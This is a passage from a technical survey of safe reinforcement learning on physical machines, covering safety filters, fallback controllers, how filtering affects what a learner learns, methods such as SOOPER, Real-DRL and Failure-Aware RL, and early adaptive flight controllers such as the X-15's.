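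A slope limit is still the better basis for a safety argument, because engineers can sometimes derive it from physics. The rover's stopping distance, v²/(2a), changes by v/a per unit of speed, which is at most 0.67 m per m/s given a top speed of 0.8 m/s and braking of at least 1.2 m/s². No comparable calculation gives the norm. But a wrong slope limit is just as dangerous as a wrong norm. If the margin in the first example could change by 4 per unit instead of 2, the trial at x = 0.5 might have had a margin of −1.

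### When the machine changes

Most of these guarantees assume that the machine does not change. SafeOpt never withdraws a certificate, and a parameter range that can only shrink cannot expand to include the lower braking strength of a worn brake. If the rover's braking strength falls to 1.3 m/s² after tests have narrowed the range to between 1.45 and 1.6 m/s², the filter allows 0.22 m for a stop that takes 0.25 m. The next brake test would reveal the fault because its result would fall outside the range, but the rover might have to brake for an obstacle first.

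Engineers can allow for wear if they know how fast it can happen. If the brakes lose at most 0.01 m/s² per day, the filter can lower its estimate by that amount every day until the next test. For a Gaussian process, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input, so that old measurements count for less than recent ones. The safe set then shrinks as its data age. In the example with β = 2, even the originally tested setting would no longer be certified once its correlation with the old reading fell below about 0.89. Engineers therefore have to repeat a trial while its setting is still certified, or they may have no action left that they know is safe.

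## How does a safety filter change what the learner learns?

A safety filter protects a machine while its controller is learning, but it also changes the data the controller learns from. Whenever the filter intervenes, the machine carries out a different action from the one the controller proposed. If the controller gets no signal that its proposed action was dangerous, it may keep proposing that action.

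### Many proposals, one outcome

When the rover is moving at its full speed of 0.8 m/s with a gap of 0.44 m, a minimal-change filter makes it brake at 0.96 m/s² or more. Whether the learner proposes to hold speed or brake at 0.5 m/s², the rover brakes at 0.96 m/s², so both proposals lead to the same next state and the same reward.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. A critic trained on such data gives the same value to every proposal below 0.96 m/s². Many learners improve by shifting their action in the direction that raises the critic's value, but in this range no small shift changes that value. Even if braking at 1.2 m/s² would earn the most reward, a learner that proposes 0.5 m/s² can discover this only when random exploration takes it past 0.96 m/s².

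With several control inputs, a minimal-change filter hides only part of the information from the learner. If a drone flies towards a wall at an angle, the filter removes the part of the command that points at the wall and leaves the sideways part unchanged, so the learner can still improve its sideways motion. A filter that switches to a fallback controller hides more, because every rejected command leads to the same fallback action.

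In practice the critic is a neural network, and its estimates are rarely perfectly flat. Markgraf and colleagues point out that aliasing can therefore affect an inaccurate critic less than an accurate one.

### Which action should the learner record?

A learner behind a filter could store, for each training step, either the action it proposed or the action the machine carried out. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain that the choice depends on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn only from the current policy's actions, so they must store the proposed action and treat the filter as part of the environment. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions chosen by any source, so they can store either action, treating the filter's as if an expert had demonstrated it.

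Storing only the filter's actions leaves the learner with no data on the actions that the filter rejected. Phan and colleagues showed how badly this can turn out with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained policies with two standard algorithms, DDPG and TRPO, for a million steps each. In one version, the fallback's action replaced every unrecoverable proposal, the learner trained on the replacement, and the run continued. In the other, the learner trained on its own rejected proposal with a penalty, and the fallback brought the run to a safe end. They then tested each policy from 1,000 random starting states and stopped a run at the first unrecoverable proposal:

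| Algorithm | Trained on | Runs with an unrecoverable proposal | Mean steps (maximum 500) | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Corrected actions | 1,000 | 15 | 62 |
| DDPG | Penalised proposals | 0 | 500 | 4,596 |
| TRPO | Corrected actions | 1,000 | 15 | 113 |
| TRPO | Penalised proposals | 0 | 500 | 4,604 |

Replacing rejected proposals with randomly chosen recoverable actions worked no better. All 1,000 test runs again ended in an unrecoverable proposal.

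When policies were trained on corrected actions, the filter kept the pole up whatever action they proposed. But the test ran each policy without its filter, so it doesn't show how well these policies would have balanced the pole with the filter on. The recorded action also wasn't the only difference between the two versions, since a rejected proposal ended the run in only one of them. A good policy earned about nine points per step, so ending a run early was itself a heavy penalty.

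A later experiment suggests that corrected actions are harmless if the training data also includes the learner's mistakes. Damare and colleagues retrained the neural network that controlled voltage in their simulated power grid. They added each proposal that triggered a takeover to the training data with a reward of −1,000. For the steps that followed, they compared recording the fallback's actions with recording what the network would have done, and found similar benefits. Recording the fallback's actions takes less work because it doesn't require simulating actions that the network only proposed.

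### Retraining while the fallback is in control

The design of Phan and colleagues, the Neural Simplex Architecture, uses takeovers as an opportunity for training. While the fallback steers, the network keeps proposing actions, and a simulation calculates where each would have led one step later. For the rover, the reward is

- −20,000 if the proposal would trigger a takeover
- 10,000 if it reaches the target
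- −1 − 20 × (distance to the target in metres) otherwise.

The network can explore freely during this time because its proposals have no effect on the rover. Phan and colleagues added random noise to the proposals, which made the retraining more effective. They also kept the million recorded steps from the initial training and replaced them gradually, which made the updates more stable.

Over 10,000 runs, the fallback was in control for about 71,000 steps, and each step produced one update. The researchers then tested the network without the filter, from the same 1,000 starting positions each time:

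| Training | Runs that would trigger a takeover | Runs out of time | Targets reached | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 100 | 35 | 865 | −9,137 |
| Plus 20,000 updates in use | 79 | 49 | 872 | −9,969 |
| Plus 50,000 updates in use | 43 | 50 | 907 | −5,315 |
| Plus 71,000 updates in use | 8 | 22 | 970 | −684 |
| Plus 3 million more updates of initial training | 78 | 43 | 879 | −3,320 |

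After 20,000 updates the network was safer, but its average return was slightly worse and more runs timed out. An engineer who judged the retraining by average return at that point might have abandoned it.

Retraining the network in use improved it more than 40 times as many updates of ordinary training did. Phan and colleagues attribute this to where the data came from. The fallback is in control mostly near the takeover boundary, where the network proposes dangerous actions, while ordinary training starts from random positions all over the course. However, the 12 obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so some of the improvement may be specific to that course. The method also needs an accurate model to score proposed actions that are not carried out. On an icy floor, a model of dry ground would reward proposals that would end in a crash.

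The artificial pancreas improved even faster. Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped its initial training early, so it had a lot to learn. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When tested without the filter, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, while the retrained network never did. The average return rose from 824 to 2,402.

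### Penalising the size of the correction

A fixed penalty marks a proposal as bad but doesn't show the learner which way to change it. Many designers therefore subtract an amount that grows with the size of the correction:

r′ = r − w‖u_L − u‖².

Here u_L is the learner's proposal, u is the action the machine carries out, and w sets the strength of the penalty. In the rover example with w = 1, the penalty is 0.92 points for proposing to hold speed, 0.21 for proposing to brake at 0.5 m/s², and zero for proposing to brake at 0.96 m/s² or more, so it now pushes the learner toward harder braking.

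This penalty gave the best results of those Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried. They also tested controllers on a small real drone that had to follow a path inside a permitted area. A controller trained without the filter followed the path poorly once they switched the filter on, because it had never learned how the filter would react. A controller trained with both the filter and the penalty flew more smoothly and accurately.

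In principle, the penalty doesn't lower the best achievable performance, because the learner can propose the corrected action itself and get the same result without a penalty. In practice, random exploration near the boundary also triggers corrections, so a strong penalty can teach the learner to stay further from it than necessary. Markgraf and colleagues found that large values of w could greatly reduce performance on a simulated pendulum. In a navigation task where the best route passes close to obstacles, the penalty slightly reduced the performance of one algorithm.

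### Passing gradients through the filter

Another approach gives the learner the filter's formula. If the filter turns a proposal u_L into Φ(x, u_L), the chain rule gives the effect of a change in the policy's parameters θ on the action carried out:

∂u/∂θ = (∂Φ/∂u_L) · (∂u_L/∂θ).

This doesn't remove aliasing. In the rover example, Φ is constant for every proposal below 0.96 m/s² of braking, so its derivative is zero there and the policy doesn't change. An inaccurate critic can't help either, because the zero comes from the filter.

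Markgraf and colleagues compared passing gradients through the filter with treating the filter as part of the environment. Their four simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum, balancing a drone, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With an algorithm that chooses one definite action per state, the first approach did slightly better on the pendulum and clearly worse on the other three tasks, where some training runs failed to converge. With an algorithm that samples its actions from a probability distribution and learns only the value of states, the two approaches produced identical updates.

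Adding a term that penalises corrections solved the convergence problem. On every task, at least one corrected version then matched or beat the environment approach with a penalty. But it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, so treating the filter as part of the environment is the better starting point for most projects.

*Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds the constraint into the network. If the network's first output breaks a barrier condition or an actuator limit, a final layer calculates several corrected actions and picks the permitted one closest to that output. The network also learns how quickly the safety margin may shrink, which is normally a fixed setting. In simulation, this method had a lower cost and ran faster than a conventional filter with a fixed setting.

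The constraint holds whatever the network's weights are, so training cannot remove it. But engineers must still supply a valid barrier function, and a permitted action must always exist. The proof also assumes continuous control. With the rover's 0.1-second steps, the barrier constant γ must stay below 10, so a designer would have to limit what the network can learn.

### Blending in the fallback before it is needed

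Cao, Zhao and colleagues argue that sudden takeovers also make learning unstable. Their method, AutoSafe, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, blends the two controllers' actions. The fallback's weight λ rises as danger approaches, and the learner's proposal gets the remaining 1 − λ. The weight depends on a safety margin m, scaled so that it is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at the takeover boundary:

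λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1).

The network learns the sharpness p, within fixed limits, along with its policy. A larger p leaves the learner with more control as it approaches the boundary. Halfway there, λ is 0.27 with p = 2 and 0.08 with p = 5; at m = 0.1, it is 0.79 and 0.60, respectively.

A small change in the learner's proposal changes the action by 1 − λ times as much, so the learner keeps getting a signal until λ reaches 1. Blending also reduces exploration near danger. If the learner's random variation has variance Σ, the action's variance is (1 − λ)²Σ, or a quarter of the original when λ is 0.5.

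Since blending alone does not guarantee safety, AutoSafe also keeps an ordinary takeover rule. At the boundary, λ becomes 1 and the fallback has full control.

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with six other safe-learning methods and an unfiltered learner. The table shows average returns over five training runs, with the number of safety violations in brackets:

| Simulated task | No filter | Switching filter | AutoSafe |
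|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 479 (74) | 385 (0) | 478 (0) |
| Regulating blood sugar | −155 (24) | −124 (0) | −131 (0) |
| Flying a drone to a target | 1 (2,437) | 18 (50) | 741 (0) |
| Steering a four-legged robot | 602 (1,896) | 1,881 (0.2) | 2,015 (0) |

The drone task provides the strongest evidence for blending. The switching filter did slightly better on the blood sugar task, and the difference on the four-legged robot task is small compared with the variation between training runs. The switching filter's 50 violations on the drone task also show that the takeover rule alone was not reliable there. AutoSafe probably avoided violations partly because it acts cautiously before reaching the boundary, and the fallback's safety proof doesn't cover that behavior.

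A further test supports the explanation that sudden takeovers disrupt learning. The fallback always steered the cart towards the centre of its track, while the learner had to stop it at a target 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m from the centre. With the switching filter and an off-centre target, takeovers stopped becoming less frequent after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's errors rose sharply. With AutoSafe, the learner relied less and less on the fallback. The learned p was also higher for targets further from the centre, which reduced the fallback's influence when it was steering to the wrong place.

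Cao and colleagues also trained a real cart and pole in three runs. A small onboard computer applied AutoSafe 50 times a second, and a remote workstation periodically sent new network weights. The cart operated safely as its performance improved and λ fell. This was online learning behind a filter, but on a machine simple enough for engineers to calculate a reliable fallback in advance.

### Does filtering limit the final performance?

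Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not lower the performance a learner eventually reaches. Let φ(x, u) be the action a perfect filter applies when the learner proposes u. The highest expected reward obtainable behind the filter satisfies

V(x) = max_u { r(x, φ(x, u)) + γ E[V(x′)] },

where γ is the discount factor and x′ is the state that follows φ(x, u). As u runs through all possible actions, φ(x, u) runs through exactly the safe ones, because a perfect filter replaces only unsafe actions, and always with safe ones. The equation is the same as for a learner that may choose only safe actions, and because of discounting it has only one solution. The best filtered policy therefore earns as much as the best safe policy.

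The theorem requires that

- the filter is perfect
- every run starts in the maximal safe set
- the machine, the rewards and the filter don't change over time
- rewards are bounded
- the learning algorithm would converge on an ordinary problem of this kind, and still explores enough behind the filter
- the same filter stays on after training.

Real filters seldom meet all of these conditions. If a filter uses a smaller safe set, the same argument shows only that the learner reaches the best policy that filter permits. A fallback that keeps control until the rover is 0.81 m from every obstacle blocks many safe actions on the way. If a filter enlarges its safe set from new data, the theorem applies only once the filter stops changing.

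The proof shows that filtering doesn't have to make the final policy worse. But it assumes that the algorithm converges, so aliasing could still slow learning or make it fail. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work.

Their experiments do show that filtering can help. In one task, a simulated car had to reach a goal among pillars. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter, a form of model predictive shielding with a learned fallback, allowed no violations in five training runs per task. On the circle task, the car also learned faster and collected more reward than without a filter, probably because it spent less time hitting the wall. On the goal task, final performance was about the same with and without the filter. But the fallback had already trained for two million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the tasks, so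 using the filter took much more training in total.

### What if the filter is removed?

The theorem covers the learned policy only when it runs with its filter. Without a penalty for relying on the filter, a policy that drives at full speed towards every obstacle and relies on the filter to brake can get as much reward as one that brakes by itself. The policy that relies on the filter crashes if the filter is switched off.

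Blending can create the same dependence. Suppose λ is 0.5, the fallback brakes at 1.6 m/s², and the best action is to brake at 0.4 m/s². The learner has to propose accelerating at 0.8 m/s² to get that result, so without the fallback the rover would speed up towards the obstacle.

Dependence on the filter matters even if nobody plans to remove it, because filters can fail. A filter that misses one dangerous action in 1,000 is good protection if the learned controller rarely proposes dangerous actions. But a controller that relies on the filter may propose a dangerous action every time it meets an obstacle, and then about one obstacle in 1,000 could lead to an accident.

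Phan and colleagues' tests without a filter show that penalties make the policy itself safer, but the rover and pancreas policies still need their filters. The retrained rover policy proposed an unrecoverable action in eight of 1,000 runs. The pancreas policy did so in none of 1,000, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

Engineers can measure this dependence without switching the filter off. They run the learned controller until the filter first rejects a proposed action, record that action, and let the fallback end the run safely. The share of runs that end this way shows how often the controller needs the filter.

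## Can a policy trained offline be improved online within its safety limits?

Researchers have trained policies beforehand and then let them keep learning on a small race car, a four-legged robot and a robot arm, each with a second controller ready to take over. The safety limits varied widely in strength. On the race car, the researchers capped the average penalty for collisions. On the four-legged robot, speed and posture were proven to stay within fixed bounds as long as the physical model was accurate enough. The robot arm had no proven limit, but it failed much less often with a filter than without one.

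### SOOPER: learning within a cost budget

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) introduces SOOPER, which starts with a policy prior, a cautious policy obtained from recorded data or a simulator. For the rover that has to get past two obstacles, the prior could be the pessimistic policy that always takes the wide detour. SOOPER keeps the prior as a fallback while a second policy, which starts as a copy of it, learns online whether the close pass is better.

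As in any constrained Markov decision process, the expected total cost must stay within a budget d. Later costs count for less, by a factor γ per step. When the learner proposes an action u in state x at step t, the monitor allows it if

C_t + γ^t Q(x, u) < d.

C_t is the discounted cost of the run so far. Q(x, u) is a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking action u once and then following the prior for the rest of the run:

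Q(x, u) = E[ Σ γ^i (c_i + λσ_i) ].

Here c_i is the predicted cost i steps ahead, σ_i is the model's uncertainty at that step, and λ sets the size of the penalty for uncertainty.

Suppose the budget is 5, γ is 0.99, and the rover has used up 3 after 50 steps. Costs from then on count for 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, of their full value. The learner proposes turning towards the close pass:

| | Predicted cost | Uncertainty penalty | Q | Expected total | In control |
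|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.42 | Prior |
| After more data | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 4.66 | Learner |

The forecast assumes that the learner acts for only one step. The rover can therefore enter the close pass one step at a time and reach places the prior would have avoided, as long as the prior could still finish the run at an acceptable cost. As in model predictive shielding, the previous check has shown that the fallback can take over, in this case the prior, without exceeding the expected budget. In the safety proof, the prior then stays in control until the run ends.

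Between runs, SOOPER updates its model of the machine and trains the learner on simulated runs in that model. A simulated run ends as soon as the monitor would switch to the prior, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there. If that estimate is 40, training rewards the learner for avoiding the switch only if it can earn more than 40 without triggering it.

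Ending runs early gives the learner a signal that a filter would otherwise hide. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the learner kept incurring high safety costs on a simulated cart and car. When runs did end early, the prior had to take over less and less often.

The learner also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Data from those states reduce σ, which lowers the forecast and lets the monitor allow more. SOOPER enlarges the safe region while it learns the task, whereas many earlier methods enlarged the region first, exploring without regard to the task. On the simulated cart, too small a bonus left the safe region too small, and too large a bonus reduced the reward during training.

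### What SOOPER's theorems guarantee

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of every training run stays within the budget. The δ allows for the model's error bounds being wrong. Even if they are right, the theorem limits only the expected cost, so individual runs can exceed the budget.

With a budget of zero, the prior would always stay in control, because costs can't be negative and so the expected total could never be below zero. A zero budget therefore wouldn't work as a ban on collisions. Wendl and colleagues list limits on particular states as future work.

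Their other theorem concerns regret, which is the total reward lost during training compared with using the best safe policy from the start. After N runs, the regret is at most proportional to

Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ measures how much information the data could provide about the machine. If Γ were constant, a hundred times as many runs would increase the total loss only tenfold, so the average loss per run would fall to a tenth. In fact Γ grows with the amount of data. The formula guarantees that the average loss disappears only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N, which is true for very smooth functions but not for all rougher ones. Still, this is more than earlier guarantees offered, since many of them covered only the final policy and allowed arbitrarily poor performance during training.

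The theorems require that

- the prior stays within the budget under every model that is plausible at the start
- the machine's true behaviour always lies within the model's error bounds
- engineers know how steeply the motion, rewards and costs can change, and have a limit on the norm of the motion function
- random disturbances are normally distributed and independent from step to step
- the machine returns to a starting state after each run.

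The regret theorem also requires that, in every state, the prior's expected future cost be no higher than the best policy's. Otherwise, SOOPER may find only the best policy it can reach safely from the prior.

Fixed data cannot fully confirm that the prior is safe, and Fiedler and colleagues found no practical way to obtain the norm. The theorem also assumes the machine stays the same. Each update keeps only the models that fit all earlier data, so if the brakes wear down, the true model may no longer be among them.

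The theoretical penalty would also make the method too cautious to use. Its formula is

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/s,

where C is the largest cost per step (or the kernel's upper bound, if that is larger), n is the number of state variables, β is the width of the confidence bounds, and s is the standard deviation of the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and s = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of just 0.001 in a single step would add about 6 to the forecast, more than the whole budget in the rover example. In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues instead treated λ as an adjustable setting and estimated σ from the disagreement between several neural networks. The theorems explain why the design should work, but they don't certify the version that ran on the car.

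### From recorded data to a real race car

To test SOOPER with a prior trained offline, Wendl and colleagues collected 2 million steps from a simulated robot that drives to a series of goals among hazard zones and movable vases. They trained a cautious policy on these data, then let it continue learning in the simulator. SOOPER improved the policy while staying within the safety limit on average, and it outperformed three other methods that started from the same policy. It also stayed within the limit on five simulated tasks, including one with a walking humanoid, in which the machine behaved differently from the one the prior had trained on.

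The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its controller chose an action 60 times a second, with delays in both the position measurements and the motors. The prior came from a simulator. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the car's reward roughly doubled on average, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout.

Wendl and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a prior trained on 25,000 steps recorded on the real car, or about ten minutes of driving. Performance again improved within the budget in five training runs. This is the most direct test of moving from offline to online learning, because the policy trained on a fixed set of real data and then kept learning on the same car. The simulator still played a part, since the data came from a policy trained in it. But 25,000 steps is a practical amount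 to record, while 2 million would take more than nine hours at the car's control rate.

The car could hit a tyre and still stay within the budget. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so a collision at 2 m/s had four times the cost of one at 1 m/s. Each step outside the arena added a cost of 1. These costs make sense for a toy car among tyres, but a car among pedestrians needs a limit that rules out even gentle collisions.

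The prior helped with learning as well as safety. In a simulated task with a smaller goal than the prior had trained on, a fallback that only braked also kept the cost within the budget, but the learner improved more slowly than it did with the prior as its fallback. Learners that started from scratch did not master the task within 200 runs, whichever fallback they had.

### Real-DRL: a fallback that also teaches

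Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, base the fallback on the laws of motion instead of recorded data. They call the learned controller the student and the fallback the teacher. The student controls the machine inside a learning region, which is a smaller region of the same shape as the permitted set of states, for example 60% as wide. The teacher takes over at the edge of the learning region. The space between the two boundaries allows for delays in the sensors, computer and motors.

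Each takeover has four steps:

1. The teacher uses the latest measurements to update a linear approximation of the equations of motion.
2. It chooses a goal inside the learning region, partway between the current state and the machine's target state.
3. A solver finds a matrix F for which the action u = F(x − goal) moves the machine towards the goal within its safety and actuator limits.
4. The teacher applies this rule until the machine is back in the learning region, and the student then regains control.

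On a desktop computer, a solver written in C took about 14 milliseconds to find F, compared with 49 for a standard Python package.

The update accounts for the machine's present posture and speed. A kick or a patch of ice still counts as model mismatch, because the measured state doesn't include it. The safety theorem assumes that this mismatch never exceeds a limit κ. Let V be the squared distance from the goal, scaled so that V = 1 at the edge of the area where the teacher's calculation applies. That area lies entirely within the permitted set. The proof shows that

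V(t+1) < αV(t) + (1 + 1/φ)κ,

where α is a number below 1 that describes how strongly the teacher pulls the machine towards the goal, and φ is a positive design constant.

Suppose α = 0.8 and φ = 1, so the bound becomes 0.8V(t) + 2κ. With suitable values for the other settings, V is below 0.49 when the teacher takes over, and the machine is back in the learning region once V is below 0.36. The size of the mismatch then determines what the bound can guarantee:

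| κ | Upper bound on V after the takeover | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.49, 0.43, 0.39, 0.35 | Back in the learning region within three steps |
| 0.05 | Rises slowly from 0.49 towards 0.5 | Stays safe, but may never return control |
| 0.15 | 0.49, 0.69, 0.85, 0.98, 1.09 | None after three steps |

Engineers have to choose κ in advance, but Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model mismatch may exceed it in unpredictable conditions such as snow squalls. Their method therefore compares each measured state with the model's prediction. If the difference implies a mismatch greater than κ, the teacher adds an action to cancel it.

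This helps only if the mismatch stays about the same from one step to the next and the motors have spare power. For example, a rover that is already braking as hard as it can on ice cannot brake harder. The proof that the teacher respects the actuator limits doesn't cover the extra action. The theorem also requires the solver to find a suitable F, which may not exist for a weak machine close to its limits.

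The student learns from both controllers. Mao and colleagues store the teacher's actions separately and use more of them in training when the machine is close to its limits. In a batch of five examples, three might come from the teacher when the machine is halfway to the limit, and all five when it is at the limit. This makes up for how rarely dangerous situations occur in ordinary operation.

In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, learning from the teacher's actions made training faster and steadier and increased rewards. After 50 episodes, the teacher rarely had to take over. Phan and colleagues had found the opposite with a similar cart, where policies trained on corrected actions failed without their filter. One difference is that Real-DRL gives more weight to the teacher's examples near the safety limits.

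### Five minutes of learning on a real robot

An earlier version of the method shows why the teacher was needed. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested it on a four-legged robot. They trained the student in a simulator to walk at 0.6 m/s, adding random delays and forces to prepare it for real conditions. They then gave the real robot a target speed of 0.35 m/s. Its speed had to stay within 0.35 m/s of the target and its body within 12 cm of the target height, and they also limited how far and how fast it could turn.

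The policy from the simulator did not stay within these limits on the real robot. It was still unsafe after learning on the robot for 20 episodes of 15 seconds without a teacher. With the teacher, the robot was safe from the first episode. In the twentieth episode, after about five minutes of learning, Cao and colleagues switched the teacher off, and the robot walked safely using only the learned policy.

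Mao and colleagues repeated this test with Real-DRL, switching off the teacher in episodes 1 and 20, and the student again learned to walk safely within 20 episodes. The student learned quickly, but one successful 15-second walk is weak evidence of how often it would fail without its teacher.

With the teacher on, Real-DRL also kept the robot safe when people kicked it, pushed it from the side or dropped a load of about 1.8 kg on its back. Some of these tests added random changes to the student's actions or a fault that interrupted the robot's computing or communication. The student was not trained on any of these disturbances.

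The two versions make different assumptions about model mismatch. Cao and colleagues assume a limit on how much the mismatch changes from one state to another. A constant push meets this condition however strong it is, because it doesn't change between states, but it can still keep the robot from reaching its goal. Their guarantee therefore also requires the mismatch to be zero at the goal. Real-DRL assumes a limit on the size of the mismatch, so its guarantee can cover a constant push that is weak enough.

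Mao and colleagues also compared Real-DRL with older methods on simulated rough ground with patches of ice. The robot had to pass four waypoints without falling or hitting anything:

| Method | Outcome | Waypoints | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime assurance | Fell | 2 | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | Collided | 2 | – | – |
| Teacher alone | Finished | 4 | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | Finished | 4 | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

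Two safe-learning methods without a fallback failed too. One fell before the first waypoint, and the other collided after passing it.

Real-DRL was 18% faster than its teacher and used 19% less energy, so the student had learned to do more than imitate the teacher. The failures of runtime assurance and Neural Simplex support the argument that a fallback is only as safe as its model. However, the comparison gives only one result per method, and the older filters might not have failed with a different fallback. The student had also learned from scratch over 4,500 simulated episodes, so this test is better evidence of how well it can eventually perform than of whether an offline policy can be improved on a real machine.

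### Failure-Aware RL: predicting failures from examples

A robot arm that pushes a fragile object or kicks a ball is harder to describe with equations. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains both the monitor and the fallback on examples. It aims to prevent failures that need human help, such as breaking an object or letting a ball roll out of reach.

Before online learning, people provide three kinds of demonstration. Some show the task, some show how to escape from a situation that is about to go wrong, and some show failures. The first kind trains the task policy and the second trains a recovery policy. A world model learns from task and failure demonstrations to predict the next few steps. The monitor adds up the predicted failures,

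risk = Σ γ^i c_i,

where c_i is the predicted chance of failure i steps ahead. If the total exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead of the task policy. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the predicted chances for the present and the next two steps are 0, 0.1 and 0.4, the risk is 0.09 + 0.324 = 0.414. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy would act.

Li and colleagues update only the task policy online. They freeze the world model, and they freeze the recovery policy too because they have too little failure data to update it reliably. Freezing both prevents a bad update from weakening the filter, but it also prevents the filter from learning from failures it misses.

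The real-world tests used a Franka arm for three tasks: pushing an object round a wall, pushing one past a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball across uneven artificial turf. Each task needed 30 to 60 minutes of demonstrations and then 50 episodes of online learning, at about five actions a second. Failures fell by 73.1% compared with the same learning method without a filter.

Average rewards rose by 11.3% during online learning, but this figure compares the filtered policy with its own starting point:

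| Task | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing round a wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
| Pushing past a moving obstacle | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
| Kicking a ball | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

Without the filter, rewards rose by 15% on average, though from a lower starting point. The filtered policy ended with higher rewards on two of the three tasks, but rewards varied so much between episodes that these differences are uncertain. The evidence is therefore stronger for the large drop in failures than for any gain in performance.

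In simulation, the filter reduced failures by an average of 43.6% across four tasks, but each task still had about 880 to 3,400 failed episodes per million steps. At the real arm's five steps per second, that would be a failure every one to four minutes. That rate might be acceptable for a cheap object in a laboratory, but not for a robot working next to people.

Both learned parts of the filter, the world model and the recovery policy, reduced failures. When Li and colleagues replaced the world model with a network that estimated the risk directly, failures in the simulated ball task rose from 879 to 1,687. When they replaced the recovery policy with a planner that searched for safe actions in the world model, failures rose to 2,023. Three standard safe-learning methods that started from the same offline policy ended with much lower rewards than Failure-Aware RL. In the task of pushing a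 puck inside a boundary, they scored between 95 and 421, compared with 4,594 for Failure-Aware RL.

Li and colleagues also prove that replacing risky actions improves learning if safe actions tend to earn more reward and the recovery policy usually chooses a safe one. This theorem concerns rewards and doesn't limit the number of failures. If the recovery policy chose a safe action 95% of the time and its errors were independent, ten interventions would include at least one unsafe action about 40% of the time.

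### Comparing the three methods

| | SOOPER | Real-DRL | Failure-Aware RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | A cautious policy that stays within the budget | Equations of motion and a limit on their error | Demonstrations of the task, of recoveries and of failures |
| Updated in use | Policy, model and cost forecast | Policy, and the teacher's calculation at each takeover | Policy only |
| Guarantee | Expected cost within a budget, with high probability | Every state within fixed limits, if the mismatch is small enough | None on failures |
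| Violations on real machines | Average cost stayed within the budget | None reported with the teacher on | 73.1% fewer failures, but not zero |
| Largest real test | Race car at 60 actions a second | Four-legged robot | Robot arm with a camera, three tasks |

Real-DRL is the best choice when a single violation could cause serious harm and engineers understand the machine's motion well. Its weak point is the limit on model mismatch, which the engineers have to justify before the student starts learning. Like other filters, it does not prevent hazards that the definition of its permitted set does not cover, such as the robot walking into someone.

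SOOPER suits safety limits on a cumulative total, such as wear or light contact, and it can handle machines with no known simple fallback. In simulation, it balanced a pole using camera images. But its monitor depends on a model that changes after every run, so a misleading batch of data could make it underestimate the future total. Failure-Aware RL needs the least knowledge of physics and is useful when failures are minor enough to demonstrate on purpose.

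Engineers could also run SOOPER behind a filter with a stricter guarantee. The filter would prevent serious collisions, and SOOPER's budget would limit wear or energy use. Wendl and colleagues have not tested this combination, and their theorems might not apply to it. If the filter switches suddenly to full braking, a small change in the proposed action can cause a large change in motion, which conflicts with SOOPER's smoothness assumption. A filter that adjusts actions gradually would fit that assumption better.

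## Which systems in use have worked this way?

Engineers let controllers adapt during operation long before reinforcement learning was used on real machines. The best-known examples are aircraft controllers, and an insulin pump now works in a similar way.

| System | What changes | When | What can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-15 rocket plane, 1961–1967 | Three gains | Continuously in flight | The pilot |
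| NASA's F-15, 2006 | 23 network weights | 80 times a second in flight | A limiter and the pilot |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance, since 2014 | Nothing | – | The pilot |
| X-62A, 2022–2023 | Whole learned controllers | Between flights | Flight limits and safety pilots |
| iLet insulin pump | Dosing settings for one person | Continuously in use | The user |

The X-15, the F-15 and the iLet use bounded parameter adaptation, in which engineers fix the control formula in advance and new data change a few numbers in it. Retraining a neural network can change millions of weights, and usually nobody can say what any one of them does. Of these five systems, only the X-62A used retrained controllers, and they did not learn in flight.

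### The X-15 and its three gains

The X-15 flew from dense air to a height of 108 km, where its tail had almost nothing to push against. One of the three aircraft therefore had a controller that adjusted its own gains, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. In pitch and roll, the electronic command was essentially

tail movement = K × (desired turning rate − measured turning rate).

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the system adjusted the gain K. The system raised K until the controls began to oscillate slightly, which meant they were on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a set size. Engineers did not need an accurate model of the aircraft's aerodynamics.

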